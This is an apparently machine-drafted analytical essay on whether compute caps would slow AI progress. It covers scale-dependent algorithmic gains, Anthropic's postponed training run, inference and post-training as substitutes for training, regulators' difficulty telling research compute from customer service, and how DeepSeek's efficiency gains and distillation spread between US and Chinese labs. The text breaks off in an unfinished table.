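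| Method | Predicted type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The bottom two rows fit the prediction, since methods that harmed the small model were nearly harmless in the larger one. The top three rows fit it less well. Methods that should help equally at any scale lost a good part of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size, and the combination lost almost half. If that continued, they would help very little at the frontier. But two sizes so close together are weak evidence of a trend, especially since each run stopped after 50,000 steps and full training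 takes about 600,000.

The larger model's reported gains also conflict with its reported errors. Both attention methods finished with a lower error than the unmodified version, which by the paper's definition should give them gains of at least 1. If the errors are right and the gains are wrong, the methods had already begun to help at 110 million parameters, which would strengthen the case for scale dependence.

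Sanderson and colleagues use published results to estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, compared with about 1.7 each for rotary embeddings and layer normalisation. They nevertheless emphasise that progress would continue if compute were frozen, because some improvements work at any scale. A freeze could still slow progress substantially, because a lab could keep making gains of 1.7 while missing most of the benefit of a method worth 50.

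The two teams disagree about which methods depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a gain of 2 at every scale, far below the other team's 7 to 11. Mixture of experts is one of the main ways developers have made recent models cheaper, so a forecast of how much a cap would affect them depends heavily on which team is right. Neither team tested the method directly.

### Why counting and measuring give different answers

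Barnett's count weights all 36 innovations equally. The Transformer counts as one, although it accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain. Several others save no operations because their purpose is to make large clusters usable.

Weighting the innovations by their value makes caps look less effective at limiting discovery. A cap of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed researchers to discover half of the innovations by number, but at least 72% of the progress by value. The Transformer, the most valuable idea of the period, was also among those that took the least compute to develop. Its experiments used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, well under the cap. The Chinchilla experiments used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP and would have exceeded it.

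Whether algorithmic progress continues under a compute cap depends on how much the cap restricts the compute needed to find a method and the compute needed to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between compute for experiments and compute for training. A cap on the size of training runs reduces the benefit of a method like the Transformer but leaves researchers free to invent it. A tight cap on all R&D compute reduces the benefit and may also stop researchers from noticing that they have found something valuable.

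Here is an invented example of that last problem. Method A makes training 1.5 times as efficient at every scale. Method B makes it only 0.7 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP, but that multiplier grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. B overtakes A at around 10^22 FLOP, and at 10^24 it makes training about 3.5 times as efficient. A lab that can't run anything above 10^20 would see B make its models worse and would probably abandon it. Sparse attention also looked harmful in the 50-million-parameter test, where it roughly doubled the training needed.

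A careful lab could do better by testing B at several small scales and extending the curve. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage this way, using models that a university can afford. But they knew what they were looking for, and small experiments can mislead even experts. Kaplan's rule came from relatively small models, and later studies found that this was part of the reason it was wrong. By the reconstruction above, following the rule in 2023 would have made training 3.7 times as expensive as necessary. A cap on experiments would make mistakes like this harder to discover.

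The argument about hidden competition depends partly on whether a cap limits the search for new methods or only their use at full scale. Under a cap on single training runs, a secret research programme can still find new methods, though it can't use them at full scale while the cap lasts. In that time it would accumulate methods whose full value nobody outside the company could estimate, and perhaps nobody inside it either.

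### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of the overall pace vary enormously. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 comes from a rate of about 2.8 a year, the source of the commonly cited "factor of three". Gundlach and colleagues get about 2.1 a year for the same period. The range in *The Closing Window* goes from 3 to 60. These differences have large consequences for anyone trying to watch AI development by watching compute. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and regulators can detect training runs down to 10^24:

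| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the capability takes only 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 60 | 1.1 |

Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree partly because they use different baselines. When mixture-of-experts Transformers are trained with more compute every year, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Both results are valid, but only the comparison with current methods shows how much more efficiency a lab can expect to gain.

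Another reason the years in the table are probably too short is that algorithmic gains may be smaller at small scales. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, the total gain over roughly a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from hardware. Applying a frontier estimate to small clusters will therefore tend to exaggerate how soon they become dangerous.

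Comparisons of published models can also overstate algorithmic progress. Models trained with more compute have tended to use better methods too, so some of the gains from scale can be mistaken for gains from algorithms. According to a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, correcting for this may reduce Ho and colleagues' total by about a factor of ten, which would lower their annual rate to roughly 2x.

The highest estimates must include more than the pretraining methods discussed so far, because at 60-fold a year the whole 22,000-fold gain would have taken about two and a half years instead of eleven. Another source of progress is the shift to reasoning models, which Ho and Berg (2025) put at the equivalent of ten times as much pretraining compute, although such models cost much more to run. If that shift happened in the same year as an ordinary threefold gain, the total gain for the year would be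 30-fold. Comparisons with older models can also include gains from distilling stronger models that didn't exist when the first developer reached the same level.

These figures don't measure how fast algorithms would improve under a cap, because they all come from a period when compute was growing quickly. A pessimistic estimate counts only the scale-independent changes in the reconstruction, which gave a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, or about 9% a year. Including the uncertain allowances for data and for splitting text raises the rate to about 26%. At 26% a year, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in the table would take 20 years. This assumes that nobody finds another method like the Transformer. There is little reason to be confident that a cap would prevent such a discovery, because the Transformer itself came from a few hours' worth of modern computing.

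### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model is a small test of how research responds when a large run has to wait. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that the run would start in January instead of November. He argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to build it safely. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced the passage explaining that the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

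Amodei expected the smaller projects that continued during the six-week delay to make up only part of the lost time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks nearly all of it will be recovered. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. He suspects the model slightly underestimates the effect.

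Amodei and Lifland are predicting slightly different things. Anthropic's next model could arrive several weeks late while the date at which AI becomes dangerous hardly moves, particularly if that date depends more on research than on any single training run. Both also made their forecasts before the postponed run had started. But they agree on the direction, and by Lifland's figure, limiting one large run may achieve little if everything else continues.

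Anthropic's postponed pretraining run has obvious weaknesses as a model for a compute cap. Anthropic kept its chips and could use them for other work, whereas a cap on R&D compute would also limit experiments. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to safety and related work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic was transferring more than 100 others. If progress slows, it will be hard to tell whether the postponement or the staff transfers caused it. Outsiders know about both only because the company announced them.

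Anthropic says it will postpone the run again if its safeguards are not good enough in January. A longer delay would be more informative because the company would eventually run out of questions that small experiments can answer.

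## Would competition move into inference, post-training and internal use?

While Anthropic's training run is postponed, the company can use its chips to run the models it already has. Developers once used inference mainly to serve customers, but they now also use it to get better answers from a model, make training data for the next one and do AI research. A cap on single training runs does not directly limit any of these uses.

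At first, such a cap would free up few chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If a cap had stopped those runs and OpenAI had moved the chips to its other research, that research would have had 11% more compute. The effect would be larger as developers added chips, because nearly all the new ones would go to something other than final runs. The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer's R&D compute grew at that rate while its final runs stayed the same size, their share of that compute would fall from 10% to 3% in a year.

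### Four ways to buy capability after the main run

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let the model reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries other approaches before it answers, and each extra step uses more computation. Developers already sell this as a setting. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new model family, describes two options for customers. "Max" gives the model more time to reason, and "ultra" by default runs four AI agents in parallel on the same task.

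A developer can also have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 7% of the time has a 52% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Someone still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be tested and hard when it is an essay.

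Reinforcement learning makes some of this improvement permanent. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. The developer therefore alternates between running the model and training it.

Finally, a developer can spend extra inference on producing good outputs and train another model on them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and the combination played better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's results directly, and the improved network made the next round of search better. Ord thinks a similar cycle could lead to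 explosive growth in the abilities of language models. But most intellectual work lacks a measure of success as clear as winning a game of Go.

A cap on single training runs would treat these methods differently:

| Method | What the compute does | Would the cap count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Improves one answer | No |
| Many attempts | Improves one answer | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Generates attempts, then adjusts the model | The adjustments, if the cap includes post-training; the attempts only if the rule says so |
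| Outputs reused as training data | Generates data, then trains a model on them | The training, but the generation only if the rule says so |

The wording matters a great deal in the last two rows. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximations that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) and running the model takes 2. Suppose a developer generates 100 solutions for each one it keeps, then trains a model of the same size on the solutions it kept. For each token kept, generation takes 200 FLOP per parameter and training takes 6, so a rule that counted only training would cover about 3% of the compute.

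Existing rules give little guidance. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the European Union's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice all fail to address inference. The EU's AI Act applies to systems that a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari considers its practical requirements for inference undeveloped. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that the Act's threshold, which counts cumulative training compute, would capture what makes reasoning models capable unless regulators interpreted that measure quite broadly.

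### How much training can inference replace?

Ord reports that a tenfold increase in inference compute often improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts a model by Villalobos and Atkinson that matches the top of that range, in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. As a rule of thumb, Ord treats a tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining, or about a fivefold increase. By this rule, a developer limited to training runs of 10^26 FLOP would need about 27 times as much inference compute to match a model trained with 10^27.

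The developer would have to pay that 27-fold cost for every question that gets extra inference, whereas it would pay for a larger training run only once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that extra inference improves only the current answer, but that a developer can save it for hard or valuable questions. Substituting inference for training might therefore be cheap for a few thousand research problems, though it would be ruinous for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

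Ord's range comes from studies published in 2021 and 2023, before the current reasoning models. Roberts and colleagues provide newer measurements from 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They asked how a developer should use a fixed training budget if its inference budget is also fixed, since a smaller model can then make more attempts. For example, with 140 billion FLOP of inference per token, a model with 70 billion parameters gets one attempt and a model with 7 billion gets ten.

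Roberts and colleagues trained much smaller models on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which is usually about 20 tokens per parameter. These models beat models that followed the rule, and the advantage remained after a round of fine-tuning. So a developer under a training cap could both run its existing models for longer and design its next model for heavy inference, which would get more out of the same training budget.

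This evidence is limited because every model had fewer than a billion parameters, the eight tasks were simple enough for models of that size, and the forecasts for large training runs are long extrapolations. The measure of success also gives credit if any attempt is right, even if the developer could not have identified which one.

OpenAI's own tests give some idea of how much a frontier model gains from more time or more agents. On ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in up to 15.1% of cases with a two-hour limit. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the newer models, reached 24.9% with the same limit and 33.7% with six hours. Tripling the time limit thus added 8.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 9.8 points gained by switching models. Running four agents in parallel helped less on tests where the model was already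 doing well, raising its score from 88.8% to 91.9% on a test of command-line work and from 90.4% to 92.2% on a test of web research.

Extra inference also has limits. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau, and that getting past it takes substantial research. Labs have pushed the plateaus back quickly, though. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. In the mathematical model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra inference beats extra training when the developer can judge answers well and the task is easy enough, but its advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. This is partly because rare successes take many attempts to find. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts needs nearly 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success.

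Inference is a poor substitute for training in some kinds of work, but a good one in mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. A lot of AI research is programming, which makes a training cap less effective at slowing AI down.

### Automated researchers under a training cap

*The Closing Window* warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. A cap on single training runs would limit how good these automated researchers were, but not how many of them a company ran.

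Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough way to compare inference compute with model capability. In their model, a lab's supply of AI research labour depends on both, with capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that one more point on the index adds as much research labour as a 16% to 35% increase in inference. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A lab limited to the older model would need between 11 and 120 times as much inference for the same amount of research labour.

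Even this calculation probably understates the handicap, because it assumes that enough copies of a weak model can do anything a strong one can. Some research problems will be too hard for the weak model however many copies work on them. The estimates also combine two studies that used different tasks and model generations. Still, they suggest that a training cap would hold back automated research considerably, even though that research would not count toward the cap.

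How much research AI does inside the labs today is hard to say, because nearly all the evidence is self-reported:

| Who reported it | What they reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | The share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, and use of tokens by internal agents grew about 22-fold |
| Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR, 2026 | AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
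| Anthropic staff, 2026 | Claude makes them about 4 times as productive |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day as in 2024 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models |

The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months, but it must have started below 1%, since a share can't exceed 100%, and it may still be small. OpenAI cautions that these adoption figures don't measure research progress. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since a model can write many of them without discovering anything.

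Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Assuming it is correct, they calculate that each point on the capabilities index has recently added about 9% to research productivity. In their model, each point would have to add about 15% for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. By this estimate, a lab's progress would slow if its staff and chips stopped growing, even with AI's help. However, they expect the 9% to rise as models improve, and a cap on single training runs would still let a lab add staff and chips.

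In at least one reported case, AI has improved the efficiency of the systems that run it. OpenAI says in an engineering post about GPT-5.6 that the model made several efficiency gains autonomously, as part of work to get more output from the same hardware and reduce wasted effort by its agents. Such gains would be especially valuable under a hardware cap, because more efficient inference lets the same chips run more automated researchers. Some of these gains will run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double.

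Like human researchers, automated ones may find methods that a capped lab can't fully use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If a cap holds T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. They also say a real cap might limit capability less if researchers have focused on methods for large training runs only because they expected the runs to keep growing.

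### Would an inspector notice?

According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips most AI developers use) to train but only a few to run. This difference is the best argument that inference is harder to observe than training. An inspector who would almost certainly notice the cluster that trained the model could easily miss a single server running a copy of it.

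A single copy would not be much of a competitor, though. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times the usual inference. If its developer followed the Chinchilla rule, the model would have about 91 billion parameters, and a 1,000-token answer would ordinarily take 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP. With 10,000 times as much inference, that answer would take about 1.7 hours on one H100 running at 30% of its peak speed. A server with eight H100s could produce about 110 such answers a day, and a site with 20,000 H100s could produce about 280,000.

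Whether the small server matters depends on what the regulator fears. If one copy of a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, 110 good answers a day may be far too many. *The Closing Window* is mainly about such dangers, and concludes that governments will find it much easier to restrict training than to contain a dangerous model afterwards. Competition between developers, by contrast, depends on volume. A company that wants to run thousands of automated researchers or give millions of customers longer reasoning needs many chips. *The Closing Window* accepts that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

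Inference is easier to spread across sites than training. A large training run works best in one data centre, but copies of a finished model can answer separate questions in separate buildings. Ord expects this to make it harder for governments to track frontier AI by watching the largest sites. Inspectors would miss some of the computing if they relied on satellite images and power connections, but much less if they counted each company's chips.

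Even with a complete count of a company's compute, an inspector could infer less about its AI progress than she once could. Caputo argues that scaling up pretraining made AI development fairly predictable for regulators, who could use "scaling laws" (the measured relationship between a model's inputs and its performance) to estimate roughly what a training run would produce. Inference has no such simple relationship, because its benefits vary widely with the task and the technique. An inspector might know that a company had doubled its inference compute without knowing whether it had more customers or better researchers.

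### Telling research from customer service

A cap on all R&D compute would in principle cover automated researchers, but they make it much harder for a regulator to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes such a cap, with a limit on single training runs as a backstop. The post suggests that a regulator could get a very rough measure of R&D compute by subtracting inference from the company's total, and use it to check the company's own figures.

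That check worked better when research and inference were mostly separate. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute: 40 for experiments and training, 45 for customers, and 15 for AI agents doing research for its staff. Subtracting all inference gives 40 units of R&D, but the true figure is 55. Under a cap of 50, the company would appear to comply while exceeding the limit by 10%. The regulator should subtract only the 45 units for customers, which requires knowing what the other inference was for.

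Hardware monitoring would not solve this. *The Closing Window* calls for mechanisms that can distinguish training from inference without being too invasive, and says that existing work needs to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. But these mechanisms would not distinguish a research agent from a customer's chatbot, because both run inference. The two may use the same model on the same machine, and differ in who requests the output and what it is used for.

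Some compute also has more than one purpose. A company might use an AI agent to fix software that both its customers and its researchers rely on. Another agent might work on the company's accounts in the morning and its training code in the afternoon. Outputs made for customers can later become training data for a new model, so a regulator's classification of the compute could be correct at the time but wrong months later.

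felipecalerof would count compute as R&D if the company controls it and the outputs benefit R&D in some way. This clearly covers synthetic data and research agents, but it may cover too much. If a company learns from its customers' conversations, then serving customers benefits R&D as well, and a strict regulator could count almost everything. A narrower test would need a judgement about how much benefit is enough.

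The post suggests relying on companies' internal records, since they already have to track their compute carefully. That is reasonable for a company that wants to comply, but a regulator would then be learning about the least visible part of the competition from the companies she is supposed to be checking. A cap on all hardware avoids this problem because it applies regardless of what the compute is used for. Under a rule requiring a minimum share of compute for outside customers, the regulator would only have to identify those customers.

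## Do efficiency gains made under scarce compute spread to other developers?

A compute cap could backfire if it pushed developers to invent methods that need less compute and that anyone could copy. The American export controls are the nearest thing to a test, because under them Chinese labs have had to compete with much less compute than their rivals. Whether the controls have had this effect depends on what those labs invented and who used it afterwards.

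### How export controls differ from a cap

Export controls hold back only the followers. American labs kept adding chips, so Chinese labs always had stronger models to study and copy. A cap on every developer would slow the leaders too, so followers would have fewer new results to learn from.

Some restricted compute also gets past the controls, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that China can narrow the computing gap with its own chips. Chinese labs have therefore been less short of compute than the rules alone would suggest.

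Chinese labs also have less to lose by sharing their methods, since they trail the frontier, and they gain users by publishing. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, most of China's AI companies let anyone download their best models, and the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If a cap applied to every developer, better methods would be one of the few advantages left, so labs would have more reason to hide them. The Chinese experience therefore probably overstates how freely methods would spread under such a cap.

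### What DeepSeek saved, and how

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, compares V3's final training run with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and Meta used 30.84 million hours on H100s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. V3 performed about as well as Llama or better with about an eleventh of the chip time.

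Most of the saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters on each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, or 10.9 times as many. That ratio accounts for almost all of the difference, since the two companies trained on similar amounts of text. Google researchers had put mixture-of-experts layers into language models by 2017, five years before the export controls. DeepSeek's achievement was to make such a sparse model train reliably and match one that uses all its parameters.

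Epoch AI names three innovations behind this:

- Multi-head latent attention compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps while it works, which saves memory.
- Shared experts are parts of the network that run on every token, so that the other parts can specialise.
- Auxiliary-loss-free load balancing spreads work evenly across the experts without adding a penalty to the training objective, which can hurt quality.

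Epoch credits shared experts, latent attention and the balancing method to V3, but only the balancing method was new to that model. DeepSeek had published shared experts in January 2024 and latent attention that May, with its V2 model. Josephson adds mixed-precision training, which does some of the arithmetic with shorter, less exact numbers.

Epoch considers V3 an impressive but fairly ordinary step in a long trend of falling training costs. A comparison with GPT-4 puts V3 ahead of that trend but not far outside it. On Epoch's capabilities index, an updated V3 from March 2025 scored 137, while GPT-4 had scored 126 two years earlier with about six times the training compute. At the usual threefold gain per year, matching GPT-4 would have taken a ninth of its compute by then. DeepSeek used about a sixth and got a considerably better model. V3 looks less ordinary next to Llama 3.1, which came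 out only five months before it, because the trend would account for a factor of just 1.6 in that time. But Llama 3.1 used a lot of compute for its performance, which makes V3's gain look larger.

The famous price of about $6 million covers only the final run. It leaves out the experiments that told DeepSeek which design to use.

### What happened to the gap

Epoch measures China's lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day and counting back to when the leading American model last scored no higher, give or take a point. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag came before V3, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

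Estimates for 2026 are in the same range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek said its V4 model trailed the frontier by three to six months, and 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

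The gap between the best American and Chinese models may be larger than a widely quoted figure suggests, because the votes behind it can miss large differences in ability. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the models were only 2.7% apart, based on scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A percentage difference between such scores means little. On the usual chess-style scale, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. They preferred GPT-5 to its cheaper "mini" version by the same margin.

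DeepSeek's efficiency helped China stay close with far fewer chips, but it didn't lead to the lab with less compute pulling ahead.

### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

In an analysis summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller write that export controls appear to have forced DeepSeek to look for savings in areas such as memory management and synthetic data, and probably spurred some of its innovations. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese labs with leading the world in research on efficient models, citing latent attention as its example.

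Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees no reason to expect labs with little compute to innovate faster. He grants that a shortage encourages them to take risks on unusual designs, while a lab with a huge training run has more to lose if such a design fails. But testing a new idea takes compute, and American labs can probably hire the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

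Rich labs also have a strong incentive to be efficient. A method that cuts compute costs by 10% saves $500 million a year for a lab that spends $5 billion a year, but only $50 million for a lab that spends $500 million. Being short of money is not enough to produce better algorithms, since university departments have far less to spend and do not lead the field.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because scarcity can change what researchers work on without making them more productive overall. DeepSeek had good reason to work on memory and communication between chips, which were its bottlenecks. But it also gave up some capabilities. According to a Chinese blogger cited by Lawfare, V4 handles only text because DeepSeek lacked the computing power and cash for more.

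The claim that scarcity caused DeepSeek's efficiency gains is hard to test because we can't observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. A cap in the United States would impose scarcity on the labs with the most money and probably the most talent. They might find more efficiency gains than DeepSeek did because they have better researchers, or fewer because they have already made many of the same gains.

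### How methods reach other developers

Efficiency gains spread most easily through publication. In 2025, Moonshot, another Chinese lab, described the design of its Kimi K2 model as similar to that of DeepSeek's V3, with the same latent attention. Ho notes that the big American labs also read the academic literature, so they can copy DeepSeek as easily as DeepSeek can copy them.

Developers can benefit from learning that a technique works, even without a paper describing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI showing its first, o1. Epoch estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's version, R1, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

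Most research spending goes on finding out what works. Epoch AI points out that a rival who learned this from the leader could match the results at much lower cost, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. But Chinese labs have still had to run their own experiments, and Ho notes that a new training run might take three months, during which the leader moves on.

Open weights give followers more than a paper does, because followers get the finished model. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats an explanation common among people its author met, that DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and other Chinese labs catch up by refining it. This is hearsay, but it fits how open models work. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights later that month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in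 U.S.-China AI Competition* quotes the researcher Chris McGuire calling K3 likely the most capable Chinese model.

Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge both to and from the leading developers. Some have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, which has less compute, and others have left universities for the large labs. Ho says that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so these moves may help the leaders more than the followers.

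Theft is the hardest channel to measure. The newsletter ChinaTalk mentions spies who could take trade secrets or a model's weights, but doesn't estimate how much they contribute. It also describes how developers can benefit legally by waiting. Vendors sell the newest datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning to the leading labs at high prices, then months later often sell them more widely at much lower prices.

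### What distillation adds

Training on a stronger model's outputs is especially useful when that model learned its skills by trial and error, because a rival can copy some of the resulting behaviour without repeating all the failed attempts. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American labs now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024.

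DeepSeek showed the effect in its own experiments. It trained smaller models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on R1's outputs. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions the gap was larger, 62.1% against 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 33.8% on the science questions.

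Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models. In a September 2026 report, it counted more than 180 million messages that five firms had collected in five months. Ho estimates that an earlier campaign by MiniMax could have yielded 100 billion tokens, and about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Anthropic is an interested party because it wants Congress to outlaw the practice, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns.

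Several writers doubt that distillation explains most of China's progress. Chan testified to a US House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is rather benign data processing, and that the campaigns Anthropic first described would have had very mixed effects. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* warns that a strong model's outputs don't always improve a model trained on them. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought the division would never overtake Claude by copying it.

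The most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that recommends action against distillation. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. By IFP's estimate, this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, but distillation lets the Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk describes the evidence for the distillation figure as scarce.

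The 13-month figure is plausible, because a 16-fold advantage would last that long if effective compute at the frontier grew about 13-fold a year. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year and algorithms have improved about threefold, for a combined growth of about 12-fold. At the 13-fold rate, 6.5 months correspond to a factor of four in compute. Ho separately guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

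The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Those totals include chips unrelated to the leading labs. Ho uses a ratio of ten between compute-rich and compute-poor labs. The table keeps the 13-fold annual growth and subtracts Epoch's seven-month lag.

| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Left for distillation and other help |
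|---|---|---|
| 16 (IFP) | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10 (Ho) | 11 months | 4 months |
| 6.4 (RAND) | 9 months | 2 months |

The last column has to cover everything that helps Chinese labs, including copied methods, staff and stolen secrets, but IFP assigns nearly all of it to distillation. ChinaTalk suspects this help is worth more than 6.5 months in total. It also thinks the true gap is about two months wider than public releases show, because American labs keep their best models internal for longer. If both estimates are right, an isolated China would be more than 15 months behind, and a 16-fold compute advantage would not fully explain the gap.

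Data on how quickly the compute needed for old capabilities falls also suggest that followers have an easier time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares training compute with benchmark scores, and estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A single pair of models in Epoch's data gives a similar rate. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released eight and a half months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, slightly outscored it with about an eighth of the estimated training compute, which works out to an 18-fold fall a year. Much of the gap between that rate and the usual estimate of threefold a year presumably comes from distillation or from tuning for benchmarks, and neither would help the leading developer.

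Defences against distillation now provide a better test of its effect. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers, and Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90% to 99% drop in the data distillers collect. Chinese labs may find ways around these defences, since gray-market sellers provide access to Claude, and the actions it takes while programming remain visible. But if distillation shortens the lag by six months and the defences hold, the lag should grow towards a year.

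### Which gains travel

A cap would help outsiders most if the gains it encouraged were easy to copy. Some kinds are much easier than others:

| Kind of gain | How a rival can get it | What the rival still needs |
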